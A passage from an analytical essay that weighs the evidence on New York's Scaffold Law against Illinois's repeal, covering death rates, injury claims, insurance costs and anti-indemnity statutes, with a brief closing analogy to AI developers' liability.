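| 1992–1995 | 8.92 | 7.25 | 5.92 |
| 1996–2005 | 6.08 | 8.29 | 5.80 |
| 2006–2011 | 4.56 | 5.95 | 4.97 |

Deaths in Illinois fell by almost a third in the decade after the repeal, while those in New York rose. This counts against the view that the law had been preventing many deaths, but it is much weaker evidence that the law had been causing them. Illinois started far above the national average and then moved close to it, which could have happened without the repeal. The four-year baseline is also short.

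The study's data don't support its similar claim about non-fatal injuries. According to the summary, Illinois had about 2.7 more injuries per 100 workers than New York "prior to repeal", but the figures behind this cover 1998 to 2006, entirely after the repeal. Earlier figures for non-fatal falls in Illinois weren't available, according to the study's notes.

Zind, in *Debate Over New York's Scaffold Law*, reports that an industry coalition still cites the Illinois comparison, along with a bridge project between New York and New Jersey where workers on the New York side made twice as many injury claims "despite identical conditions". But the bridge figure counts claims rather than injuries, and a worker with the same injury has more reason to claim in New York, where the law is more generous.

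Insurance premiums depend on how much insurers pay for each accident as well as on how many accidents there are, so higher premiums don't show that sites are more dangerous either. *New York's 'scaffold' law driving up costs; hurting economy* (Washington Examiner, 2025) covers a trade association's report that puts construction insurance in New York at 200 to 500 per cent above other states. If the figure is right, New York would need to get a lot of safety in return to justify the cost.

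*Preventing construction deaths* examines construction death rates in more states and over a longer period, from 1992 to 2016. States that let small firms go without workers' compensation insurance had higher death rates. This fits the theory that firms take more care when they have to pay for injuries, either directly or through insurance premiums. But these states may also differ in other ways, such as having more small firms or less training.

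Nobody seems to have measured whether anti-indemnity statutes reduce injuries, even though legislatures passed them partly for that reason. States adopted these laws in different years, so a researcher could compare injury rates before and after each one took effect. Until someone does, the claim that builders take more care when they can't shift the cost of their own negligence to a subcontractor rests on theory, and so does the same claim about AI developers.
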